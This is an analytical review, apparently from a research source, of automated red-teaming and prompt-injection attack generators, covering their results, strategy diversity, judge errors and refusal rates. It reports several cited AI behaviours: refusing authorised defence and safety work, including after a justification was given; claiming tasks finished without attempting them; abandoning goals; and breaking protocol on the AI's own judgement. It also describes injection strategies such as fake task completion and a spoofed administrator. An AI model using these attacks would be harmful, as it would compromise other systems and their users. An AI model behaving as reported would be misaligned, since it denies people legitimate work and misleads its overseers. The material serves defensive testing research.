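OpenAI measured all of GPT-Red's published results itself, and outsiders can't easily check them because OpenAI keeps the model internal. The best-known result comes from scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, which OpenAI recreated on its own systems with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

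Part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. The fair measure of the training's effect is therefore the smaller gap between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with the same access.

The competition also fixed the scenarios in advance, so the comparison could not have shown whether people find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, as Wallace and colleagues caution they may.

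OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, an outside company, had built the agent. GPT-Red had to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation and then achieved all three goals on the real agent, using false information that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Attacks developed in a simulation can therefore work on a live system. But most outside attackers would have no such simulation, and a test on one vending machine can't establish how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

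In a further test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. Both ran three times with the same tools. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. So the extra training may add little when the target is easy to attack.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the new model in several ways:

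| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Held-out sets of indirect injections | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

The 0.05% figure means that about one direct injection in 2,000 worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures resistance to GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had already used in training. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 did, so it could not learn from this model's weaknesses. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better, as PromptFuzz's new search did against a retrained target.

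The held-out sets were harder because they included kinds of task missing from GPT-5.6's training and the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks. Only the weaker half was used in training. Wallace and colleagues warn that scoring errors keep any model from a perfect result on some of their tests. Even so, these results are too far below 100% for the 0.05% to be read as GPT-5.6's general failure rate for prompt injection.

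OpenAI reports that the gains in robustness did not cost GPT-5.6 any of its normal capabilities, and that it also tested for unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on when it began using earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its products. The first model trained this way was GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. It is therefore unclear whether comparisons between releases should count GPT-5.2 as before or after the change. GPT-5.1, the target in the comparison with human testers, came before the change in both accounts.

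Wallace and colleagues also write that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. Its results are strongest for text prompt injections, and a tester who needs the other kinds of attack has less reason to rely on those results.

### Goals the generator has never seen

Testers often want to try goals that nobody thought of when the generator was trained. Self-RedTeam offers little guidance here, because its main tests on outside benchmarks measure how well the defender resists attacks. GPT-Red's 84% did involve new goals, but the attacks were still prompt injections, and GPT-Red could revise them after seeing the target's replies.

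In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a larger change of goal. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 15 goals, most of which involved offensive, threatening or sexual replies. They then tested it on six other goals that involved code, such as getting the target to produce malware or recommend software packages that don't exist.

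The generator receives each goal described in ordinary language. A larger model turns the description into specific examples, possible disguises and a scoring guide, so the method works even if nobody has built a judge for that goal. During training, an attack scored 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed, with 0.2 deducted for output in the wrong format.

| Goals | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
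|---|---|---|
| 15 used in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| 6 unseen | 20.87% | 29.35% |

The generator improved by 51 percentage points on goals it had trained on and by 8.5 points on unseen goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. But a tester would not have known to choose it, because the version that reached 29.35% had done best in validation.

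The judges differed between the two rows. A language model with a scoring guide judged the familiar goals, and software from garak, an open-source testing tool, judged the unseen ones. Such software can be crude. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the malware check tested only whether the reply contained code, so a harmless script could count as a success.

Part of the weakness on unseen goals came from errors made before the generator wrote anything. For some of these goals, the trained and untrained versions both scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal while producing its examples, so the generator attacked one goal while the software checked for another. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend vetting goal descriptions carefully. A person could also catch many such errors by reading a few of the examples before the campaign starts.

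Longer training didn't always help. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. On average, the untrained generator's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unseen goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor generators.

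A tester with a new goal should run the untrained model alongside the trained one. This takes few extra resources, and the untrained model may find attacks that the trained one has learned not to produce.

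## Do more successful attacks mean a better test?

A developer can compare two attack generators by training the target on each one's attacks and seeing which version better resists attacks that neither generator wrote. When *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared RL-Hammer and PISmith this way, the generator that broke the target more often, which a tester would usually pick, mostly gave the weaker defence.

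### Training on two collections of attacks

He et al. set up Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as an agent and had each generator attack it on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a set of simulated agent tasks. Each pair combines a user's request with an attack goal. The generators trained for 250 steps, and the researchers kept every attack that succeeded during training. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, even though its settings allowed 32,000 attempts and PISmith's allowed 16,000.

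The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The final test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, while TAP and a genetic search could each try about 250 versions per case. The highest attack success rate of the three was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

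They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and also with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to act under attack as it did on the same task without an attack. The table gives the worst-case rate, with the number of cases out of 40 in brackets.

| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
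| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

Training on PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but only the first gap is large. In the other three together, attacks succeeded 24 times after training on PISmith's collection and 22 times after training on RL-Hammer's, a difference that could easily be chance. On Llama, the two generators collected almost the same number of attacks, 1,783 and 1,671, so there was little difference in quantity to test.

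He and colleagues picked the 40 cases, ten from each of AgentDojo's four environments, from those in which a simple fixed attack had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. They did this to save computation, because running both searches on all 420 available cases could take 209,160 runs for each defence. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often the trained agents would fail in general. They describe the result as a stress test, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, advises readers to treat it as one.

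A less capable agent can look safer than it is, which may explain part of the first gap. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks still completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the original model's 61.9%, while the other copy completed 54.6%. The low rates for Llama after supervised training have a similar problem. It completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, so some attacks probably failed because the agent could no longer do much.

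The study therefore shows that one generator can find far more successful attacks than another without giving the developer better training material, but not that collecting more attacks makes a defence worse.

### Why varied wording can hide a repeated strategy

He and colleagues suspect mode collapse, in which the attack generator keeps reusing one successful strategy. Each success adds to the count, but the defender then trains on thousands of versions of the same attack and may learn to resist only that one.

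Both generators had some protection against repetition, but it applied only to the text of the attack. PISmith's bonus for varied wording shrinks once attacks succeed often enough, which is when a generator is most likely to start repeating one attack. Wen and colleagues tried rewarding variety in RL-Hammer, but its generator could earn those rewards with superficial changes.

Comparing meaning doesn't solve the problem, because most of an attack's meaning concerns its subject. Suppose one email tells the assistant that its summary is finished and that its next job is to send out the marker BLUE-HERON-42. Another says that a calendar check is complete and that the assistant should now accept a meeting. Their embeddings would probably be far apart, even though both emails use the same strategy of pretending that the user's task is over. Two emails about the same marker can also look alike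 but use different strategies, and a single email can combine several.

A tester can push a generator towards other strategies indirectly, as OpenAI did by training GPT-Red against several defenders. PIPETTE instead tries to measure the strategies themselves.

### How PIPETTE identifies a strategy

PIPETTE builds a dictionary of strategies from the attacks that have already worked:

1. A small language model picks out the parts of each attack that redirect the agent. For each part, it writes an explanation that leaves out details such as names and account numbers.
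2. Another model computes an embedding of every explanation.
3. A program looks for 32 typical patterns, so that it can rebuild each explanation approximately by combining a few of them.
4. A language model gives each pattern a name and description, and the program merges patterns whose descriptions are nearly the same.

The third step, called sparse dictionary learning, minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

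X contains the explanations, D the patterns, and Γ the amount of each pattern in each explanation. The first term grows when the patterns reconstruct the explanations poorly. The second grows when reconstructing an explanation takes large amounts of many patterns, and α sets the weight of this term. Without the second term, the program could describe every explanation as a mixture of all the patterns, from which a reader would learn little about how the attack works.

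In one resulting pattern, the attacker claims that the current task is finished and then gives the agent a new one. In another, the attacker presents the request as an item in the agent's own workflow, such as an entry in a to-do list.

When a new attack succeeds, PIPETTE finds the patterns that best rebuild its explanations and shows the top five to a larger language model. That model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. PIPETTE converts the rating to an explainability score between 0 and 1, and the generator earns

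reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A working attack earns nothing extra if the dictionary fully explains it, 0.5 if its score is 0.5, and 1 if its strategy is entirely new. A failed attack earns 0 however unusual it is, so the generator can't earn the reward by writing gibberish.

Suppose the generator writes six emails and all six get the marker out. Under ordinary GRPO, all six earn the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from the group. PIPETTE adds a reward for strategy. Five of the emails claim that the user's task is finished, which is already in the dictionary, so they score 1 and earn a strategy reward of 0. The sixth uses the to-do list, which is not in the dictionary, so it scores 0 and earns a strategy reward of 1. These rewards give advantages of −0.45 for each of the first five and 2.24 for the sixth.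 PIPETTE gives the strategy reward half the weight of the reward for success, so the advantages become −0.22 and 1.12 before a final rescaling, and training favours the to-do list.

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. After the next rebuild, the dictionary should include the to-do list, and further emails of that kind will get almost no extra reward. Records of earlier strategies stay in the collection, so the generator can't get the reward by alternating between two old strategies.

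### Did the older generators run out of strategies?

He and colleagues also used the dictionary to look for mode collapse. They ordered each generator's successful attacks by when it found them, built a dictionary from everything found up to each point, and measured how well that dictionary explained the ChatInject attacks. If a generator keeps finding strategies that other attackers use, this score should keep rising.

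RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after the first 50 steps. The score for PIPETTE's own generator later reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

The fall in PISmith's score shows a weakness in the measure, because a collection that only grows can't lose strategies. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the calculation, leaving fewer of the fixed number of patterns for rare ones. The score therefore depends on how often a strategy occurs as well as whether it occurs. The comparison also uses only one family of unseen attacks, and nobody has checked the grading model against human labels.

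He and colleagues chose to divide the attacks into 32 patterns after trying 16, 32 and 64. A different number would have divided the same attacks more coarsely or finely, so the 32 patterns don't mean that there are 32 strategies.

### What PIPETTE achieved

PIPETTE's generator broke 70.54% of the task pairs on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 successful attacks, more than PISmith did. Training on them gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings: 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised training on Qwen3-4B, and 10.0% and 5.0% respectively on Llama. In this case the largest collection produced the strongest defence, so a tester can't assume that a high count is either a good or a bad sign.

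PIPETTE's attacks may have been better training material partly because they covered the tasks more evenly, and not only because of the strategy reward. At each step, its generator wrote 6 attacks for each of 12 task pairs. RL-Hammer and PISmith worked on 4 pairs per step, with 32 and 16 attacks per pair respectively. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE drew a task pair 3,000 times and the other two did so 1,000 times each. A run with PIPETTE's sampling but no strategy reward would separate the two effects, but the experiments that remove parts of PIPETTE concern only the defender's training.

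The full system also trains the defender differently. The agent learns to check whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before, and five fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. He and colleagues also tested three models with the two searches, which succeeded in between 0% and 10% of the 40 cases after this training. The largest fall was on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where the genetic search's success rate dropped from 92.5% to 10%.

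A small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks for those searches, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might do better. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so no generator could learn the hardened agents' new weaknesses.

### Errors by the judge

Software checks decided whether an attack in AgentDojo had succeeded. For jailbreaks, the judge is usually a language model, and its mistakes affect the count of successful attacks. Two useful measures of a judge's accuracy are precision, the share of the replies it flags that really are successes, and recall, the share of the real successes that it flags.

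*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human reviewers on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The number of successes a judge reports equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would therefore report about 117, which makes the target look slightly less safe than it is. The chat model with the lowest recall would report at most 7, which makes the target look much safer than it is.

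*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a harsher verdict. Its researchers collected replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests, and had people label 6,642 of them. On a balanced selection of these replies, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance. But people had labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy cases, such as plain refusals, were mostly gone. A judge wouldn't be wrong about half of all replies. The flagged replies are nonetheless the ones that an automated report would count as successes. Going by the paper's counts, people confirmed only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper's text gives this share as 78%, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

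Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from the judge's errors. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and resends it, up to 10,000 times in this study. Each reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem. For several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each case instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are real successes and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack worked at least once is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five, and 92% with ten. Errors on the same case are probably not independent,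 so a person should still read some of the replies.

A judge can also distort a comparison between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge flags, and f the share of failures it flags by mistake. In their example, attacks on two targets both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures on the first target, and 90% and 30% on the second. The second target looks less safe only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on its replies.

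A tester who knows t and f can undo the distortion:

p = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first target and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second. But the tester needs human labels for replies from each target, because the judge's overall accuracy would be 80% for both and wouldn't show that its error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

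### Attempts, cases and repeated tries

Even with a perfect judge, neither the rate per attempt nor the rate per case is enough on its own. Suppose attacks on two targets both succeed in 20% of attempts. On the first target, 20 of 100 cases succeed every time and the other 80 never do. On the second, every case has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. After 49 attempts per case, still only 20% of cases have succeeded at least once on the first target, compared with almost 100% on the second.

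These two targets need different repairs. The first has a few weaknesses that attacks reliably exploit, and a developer can look for them one by one. Most attempts against the second fail, but anyone who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Reporting only the success rate per attempt would make the targets look identical, while reporting only the rate per case would make the first look five times safer.

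Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they sampled 49 replies from Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests. As they raised the temperature, the success rate per attempt stayed at about 20% over most of the range. But the share of requests with at least one success rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes and each case gets 250 independent attempts, about 92% of the cases where every attack failed will still show at least one success. A judge that is accurate enough for one attempt per case can therefore be useless for a long search.

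### 674 attacks in three hours

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from their security company, Dreadnode, that runs whole campaigns. The operator states the goals in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, writes the code, runs it and sorts the results. In a case study published in May, one operator used it on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The campaign covered 68 goals with three attack methods, including TAP and Crescendo, which works up to a harmful request over several messages. Each method used requests in their original form or with one of four alterations, such as a role-play frame or Base64 encoding.

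The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the paper reports a success rate of about 85%. An attack here is a whole search for one goal, and the 674 attacks contained 7,727 separate trials. The results allow several success rates:

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreaks, per trial | 401 of 7,727 | 5.2% |
| Full jailbreaks, per attack | 401 of 674 | 59.5% |
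| Full or partial jailbreaks, per attack | 421 of 674 | 62.5% |
| Everything recorded as a finding, per attack | 573 of 674 | 85.0% |

(The first rate counts at most one success per attack.)

The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 85%, but the last row matches that figure. If the figure does come from that row, it includes many failed attacks. The platform rated 421 findings as medium severity or higher, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152 findings had low severity and would then come from attacks that the platform itself classified as refusals.

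The agent may instead have succeeded on 58 of the 68 goals, which is also 85%. But the paper gives success rates of 100% for two of the three methods and 96% for TAP. If all these percentages counted the same thing, the overall rate couldn't be lower than the rate for every method, so at least some of them must use different definitions.

The choice of judge adds more doubt. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so the search could build on Kimi K2's mistakes without a second model checking them. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets people reclassify results, but they give no precision or recall for Kimi K2's judgments in the case study.

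The campaign can still serve as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", for which a single harmful reply confirmed by a person is enough. Meta's developers can also use the breakdown to decide where to look for weaknesses. The reported success rate was 80% for unaltered requests, 75% for those in Base64, and 100% for each of two kinds of persona and role-play framing. These rates share the problems of the overall figure, but they suggest that the model's resistance was weak even to undisguised requests.

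The 674 attacks are much weaker evidence of breadth. They average about ten per goal and come from at most 15 combinations of method and alteration. Attacks that share a goal or a method will often succeed or fail together, as mutants of the same seed do. The platform listed 232 critical findings, but with only 68 goals, many of them must be repeated successes on the same goal. Nobody sorted the findings by strategy, so they could represent anywhere from a handful of weaknesses to dozens.

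The speed is also hard to interpret. Dheekonda and colleagues compare their three hours with the weeks operators spend building such campaigns by hand, but they didn't time a human team on the same task. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers, and that results on Llama Scout reveal little about the strongest current models. The developers estimate that a full assessment would take days. Someone would then have to decide which of several hundred findings reflect real risks, and this takes longer the more findings there are.

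### What a report should state

A useful report gives the number of distinct strategies that worked, how the tester told them apart, and how many successes each one accounts for. Suppose 40 emails extracted the marker, and 37 of them claimed that the user's task was finished. Reporting only "40 successful attacks" or "four successful strategies" would omit the most useful fact, which is that one strategy accounts for 37 of the 40 successes. The tester should read a few attacks from each group, since automatic sorting depends on settings such as PIPETTE's 32 patterns.

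The report should also give the number of attempts allowed per case, the number made, and the success rates per attempt and per case. If the search stopped at the first success, the report should include that too, because the rate per attempt then depends on when each search stopped. Listing each case with its own success rate is even better, because it lets readers distinguish a weakness that can be exploited on every try from one that was exploited once in 200 tries.

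The report should say which model or program acted as the judge and what it counted as a success. It should also give the judge's precision and recall on a sample that people labelled, with separate figures for each target and method. That sample has to include replies that the judge marked as failures, because people who check only the replies it marked as successes can measure precision but can't find the successes it missed.

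A test report should state how severe each weakness is, separately from how often the attack succeeds. Dreadnode's platform bases severity on the category of harm and how completely the target complied. Under that rule, a job description with gendered language received the same top compliance score as a ransomware program, and a severity only one level lower. For an agent, the report should describe what the attacker gained, whether the user had to approve the action, and whether anyone could undo it. A weakness that lets an email extract a real secret once in 200 attempts may need fixing before one that lets an email make the assistant write a rude summary every time.

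## What happens when the generator refuses to write attacks?

A generator may refuse to write some of the attacks in a test plan, probably most often those that test for the most serious harms. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a request for a jailbreak or a malicious email looks harmful.

### Why a legitimate test looks like misuse

A tester might ask for an email that would make an assistant forward everything in an inbox, and a criminal would ask for the same email in much the same words. The requests differ in who owns the assistant, whether the owner agreed to the test, and whether the inbox holds real mail. The tester can state that the test is authorised, but the generator usually can't check the statement, and a criminal can copy it.

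Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's red-teaming agent sometimes refused to put together legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. The article gives self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples of sensitive categories. According to the article, Dreadnode had Kimi write and judge the attacks on Llama Scout for this reason. (The article calls the model Kimi 2.5, while Dheekonda and colleagues list it as Kimi K2.) The paper's description of the study doesn't name the model that ran the agent itself, so it is unclear whether using Kimi solved the problem. Dreadnode's tests on those weapons and on child safety were still unfinished when the article appeared.

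Models also refuse safety research that involves no attack. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as work to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself. GPT-5 did not refuse in this way.

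The researchers saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text because the text described the study's test scenarios. It also refused to edit transcripts until a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. The early version of Opus 4.5 still refused after reading the same file, so a justification that persuades one model may not persuade another.

### How often models refuse authorised work

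*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It analysed 2,390 single-message requests from authorised defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 10.2%.

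The rate also depended on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none of those about reading logs. The wording mattered too:

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Without terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With such terms | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
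| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same requests with the statement removed | 13.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same tasks. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. They also report that models refused 50% of requests that had both a sensitive term and a statement of authorisation. But the paper's percentages imply only about ten such requests, so that figure is weak evidence.

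Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic answers as refusals, which raises the refusal rates. The three models date from 2024. The students were asking for help with defence, and models might refuse more often when asked to write an attack.

Other studies report very different rates:

- Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, found in preliminary tests that GPT-4, a model from 2023, refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.
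- *PentestEval* (2025) recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs in which models wrote or revised code to exploit a software flaw, or 0.93%.
- *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 attacks, presented as authorised penetration testing, with four models. No refusal lasted after the software repeated the authorisation once.

The last result seems to contradict Campbell and colleagues' finding that authorisation makes refusals more likely, but the models and tasks differed, and a count of lasting refusals leaves out those that the reminder overcame. Testers evidently can't assume a general refusal rate and have to measure it for each generator and category of attack.

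Measuring refusals takes care because other failures can be mistaken for them. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. The final version withdraws that figure because the supposed refusals were errors from an overloaded service.

### How refusals make a target look safer

Suppose a tester requests 100 attacks meant to elicit rude replies and 100 meant to elicit help with a dangerous chemical. The generator refuses 2 of the first group and 85 of the second, leaving 98 attacks for rude replies and 15 for the chemical. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that none works is under 1% for rude replies but 46% for the chemical. The test is therefore much more likely to miss the more serious weakness, even though the target is equally vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

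The choice of denominator can add to the error. If the tester counts refused requests as failed attacks, the expected success rate is 4.9% for rude replies and 0.75% for the chemical. Dividing by the number of attacks sent gives 5% for both, but only if the 15 chemical attacks the generator wrote resemble the 85 it refused to write. The 15 are probably milder, since the generator did not refuse them.

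A generator that omits certain techniques can mislead a tester, as can one that omits certain goals. In *AutoPI* (2026), an attacker free to adapt its injections beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, beat it in 64%. A generator that avoided this technique would have missed a serious weakness. As *AutoPI* points out, developers also train on the successful attacks, so omitting a technique from testing can leave the system without a defence against it.

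Owiredu-Ashley's pilot shows how refusals can distort a comparison between targets. A model adapted to write attacks held one conversation of up to ten rounds with each of three targets for each of five goals. The attacker still refused three times, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini had no attack to resist in those rounds. The other two targets, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, lost no rounds this way. The paper reports that Gemini lost 3 of 10 possible rounds, but its averages imply 3 of 41, so the effect was probably small here. If the attacker had refused as often as GPT-4 did, the comparison would have been useless.

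Refusals are easiest to miss when they don't look like refusals. When Souly and colleagues had models work without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often reported a task as finished without having attempted it. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker gradually stopped pursuing its goal in preliminary conversations of more than about 15 rounds, and began to thank the target for its thoughtful answers. Software that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss both behaviors, which is another reason to read a sample of the attacks.

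How to count visible refusals depends on what the test measures. *PentestEval* repeats refused runs and leaves the refusals out of the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts them as failures on one of its benchmarks and reports the refusal rate separately. Counting them as failures makes sense when the test measures how useful the generator is. If it measures how well the target resists attacks, a refused request provides no evidence, because the target never received anything. A report on the target should therefore give, for each category, how many attacks the tester requested, how many the generator wrote, and how many reached the target.

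### What testers do about refusals

The easiest response is to describe the task more narrowly. A request for an email that would make a test assistant reveal the marker BLUE-HERON-42 is less alarming than a request for one that steals secrets, and it describes the test more accurately. This works better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because no marker can fully substitute for a target's willingness to give dangerous advice. The effect of rewording is also hard to predict. When Souly and colleagues stopped telling the model that ran their tests to look for misbehaviour in ordinary research tasks, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5.

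Some model providers offer verified access instead. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved specialists get models that refuse less often, though clearly harmful actions remain banned. This addresses the problem directly, because the provider checks users in a way the model can't. But specialists complain that even after verification, the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Both programmes are for cybersecurity, so they may not help someone who tests a chatbot's answers about self-harm.

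Verification also takes time and requires the tester to give up some privacy. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes Claude stopping partway through a security check of the engineer's own product. The engineer objects to waiting several working days for a decision, handing over an identity document and losing exemptions from data retention. This is one person's account, but delay is harmful during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) warns that increasingly restrictive models are slowing security teams as they respond to incidents.

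AI companies can use helpful-only models, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used one as the attacker and found that revising an attack after each reply worked better than making independent attempts. Such a model removes most of the coverage problem, but outside testers can rarely get one. Nothing in its training stops it from writing something dangerous, so the company has to restrict both who uses it and what it may produce.

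Other testers run openly available models on their own machines, including versions with the refusals removed. Local models also keep details of unrepaired flaws inside the organisation, which InternetUA gives as a reason to use them. However, a model that refuses less isn't necessarily a better tester. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four ordinary models with altered versions on 30 small, authorised security tasks. Each version attempted every task five times.

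| Model | Ordinary version succeeded | Altered version succeeded | Altered version's runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Unsafe actions included trying to leave the test environment and writing attack instructions that someone could reuse elsewhere. The altered Llama model mostly failed because it could no longer use its tools properly. Neither version of Gemma 4 31B visibly refused anything, so the gains for that model did not come from fewer refusals. The altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary programming tasks, so they may have been more capable in this setup. A tester who switches to an altered model should therefore check that it can still do the work, and can't rely on it to stay within the limits of the test.

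### Should the generator's judgement be the limit?

In an attack tool, the generator's refusals keep strangers from misusing the model and limit what the tool writes for authorised users. A tester needs to relax the first restriction and keep some of the second, but both depend on the same trained behaviour. A generator that is more willing to write attacks will therefore probably also be more willing to write material that nobody should have.

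The evidence shows that models refuse some requests they should accept and accept some they should refuse. Campbell and colleagues' models refused many authorised defenders, while the four models in the 400 attack runs all continued after a claim of authorisation that they couldn't check. Because generators receive so many requests, even rare failures matter. If a generator refused 99% of requests for forbidden text, 1,000 such requests would still produce about ten forbidden texts.

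The difficulty remains with more capable models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether models follow rules when working in a team. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. They failed mainly by deciding for themselves that breaking a rule was harmless. In a simulated resuscitation, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a surgeon's request to shock a patient who had a guide wire in a vein. In 89% of those runs, they then ordered the wire removed so they could give the shock, which the team's protocol also forbade.

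Every request to an attack generator comes with the explanation that it is only a test, so the generator will have many reasons to make exceptions. This is a reason to put firm limits in software outside the generator, where no explanation can change them. David and Gervais similarly argue for judging safety at the boundary of the whole system, where permissions, tools and outputs are all visible.

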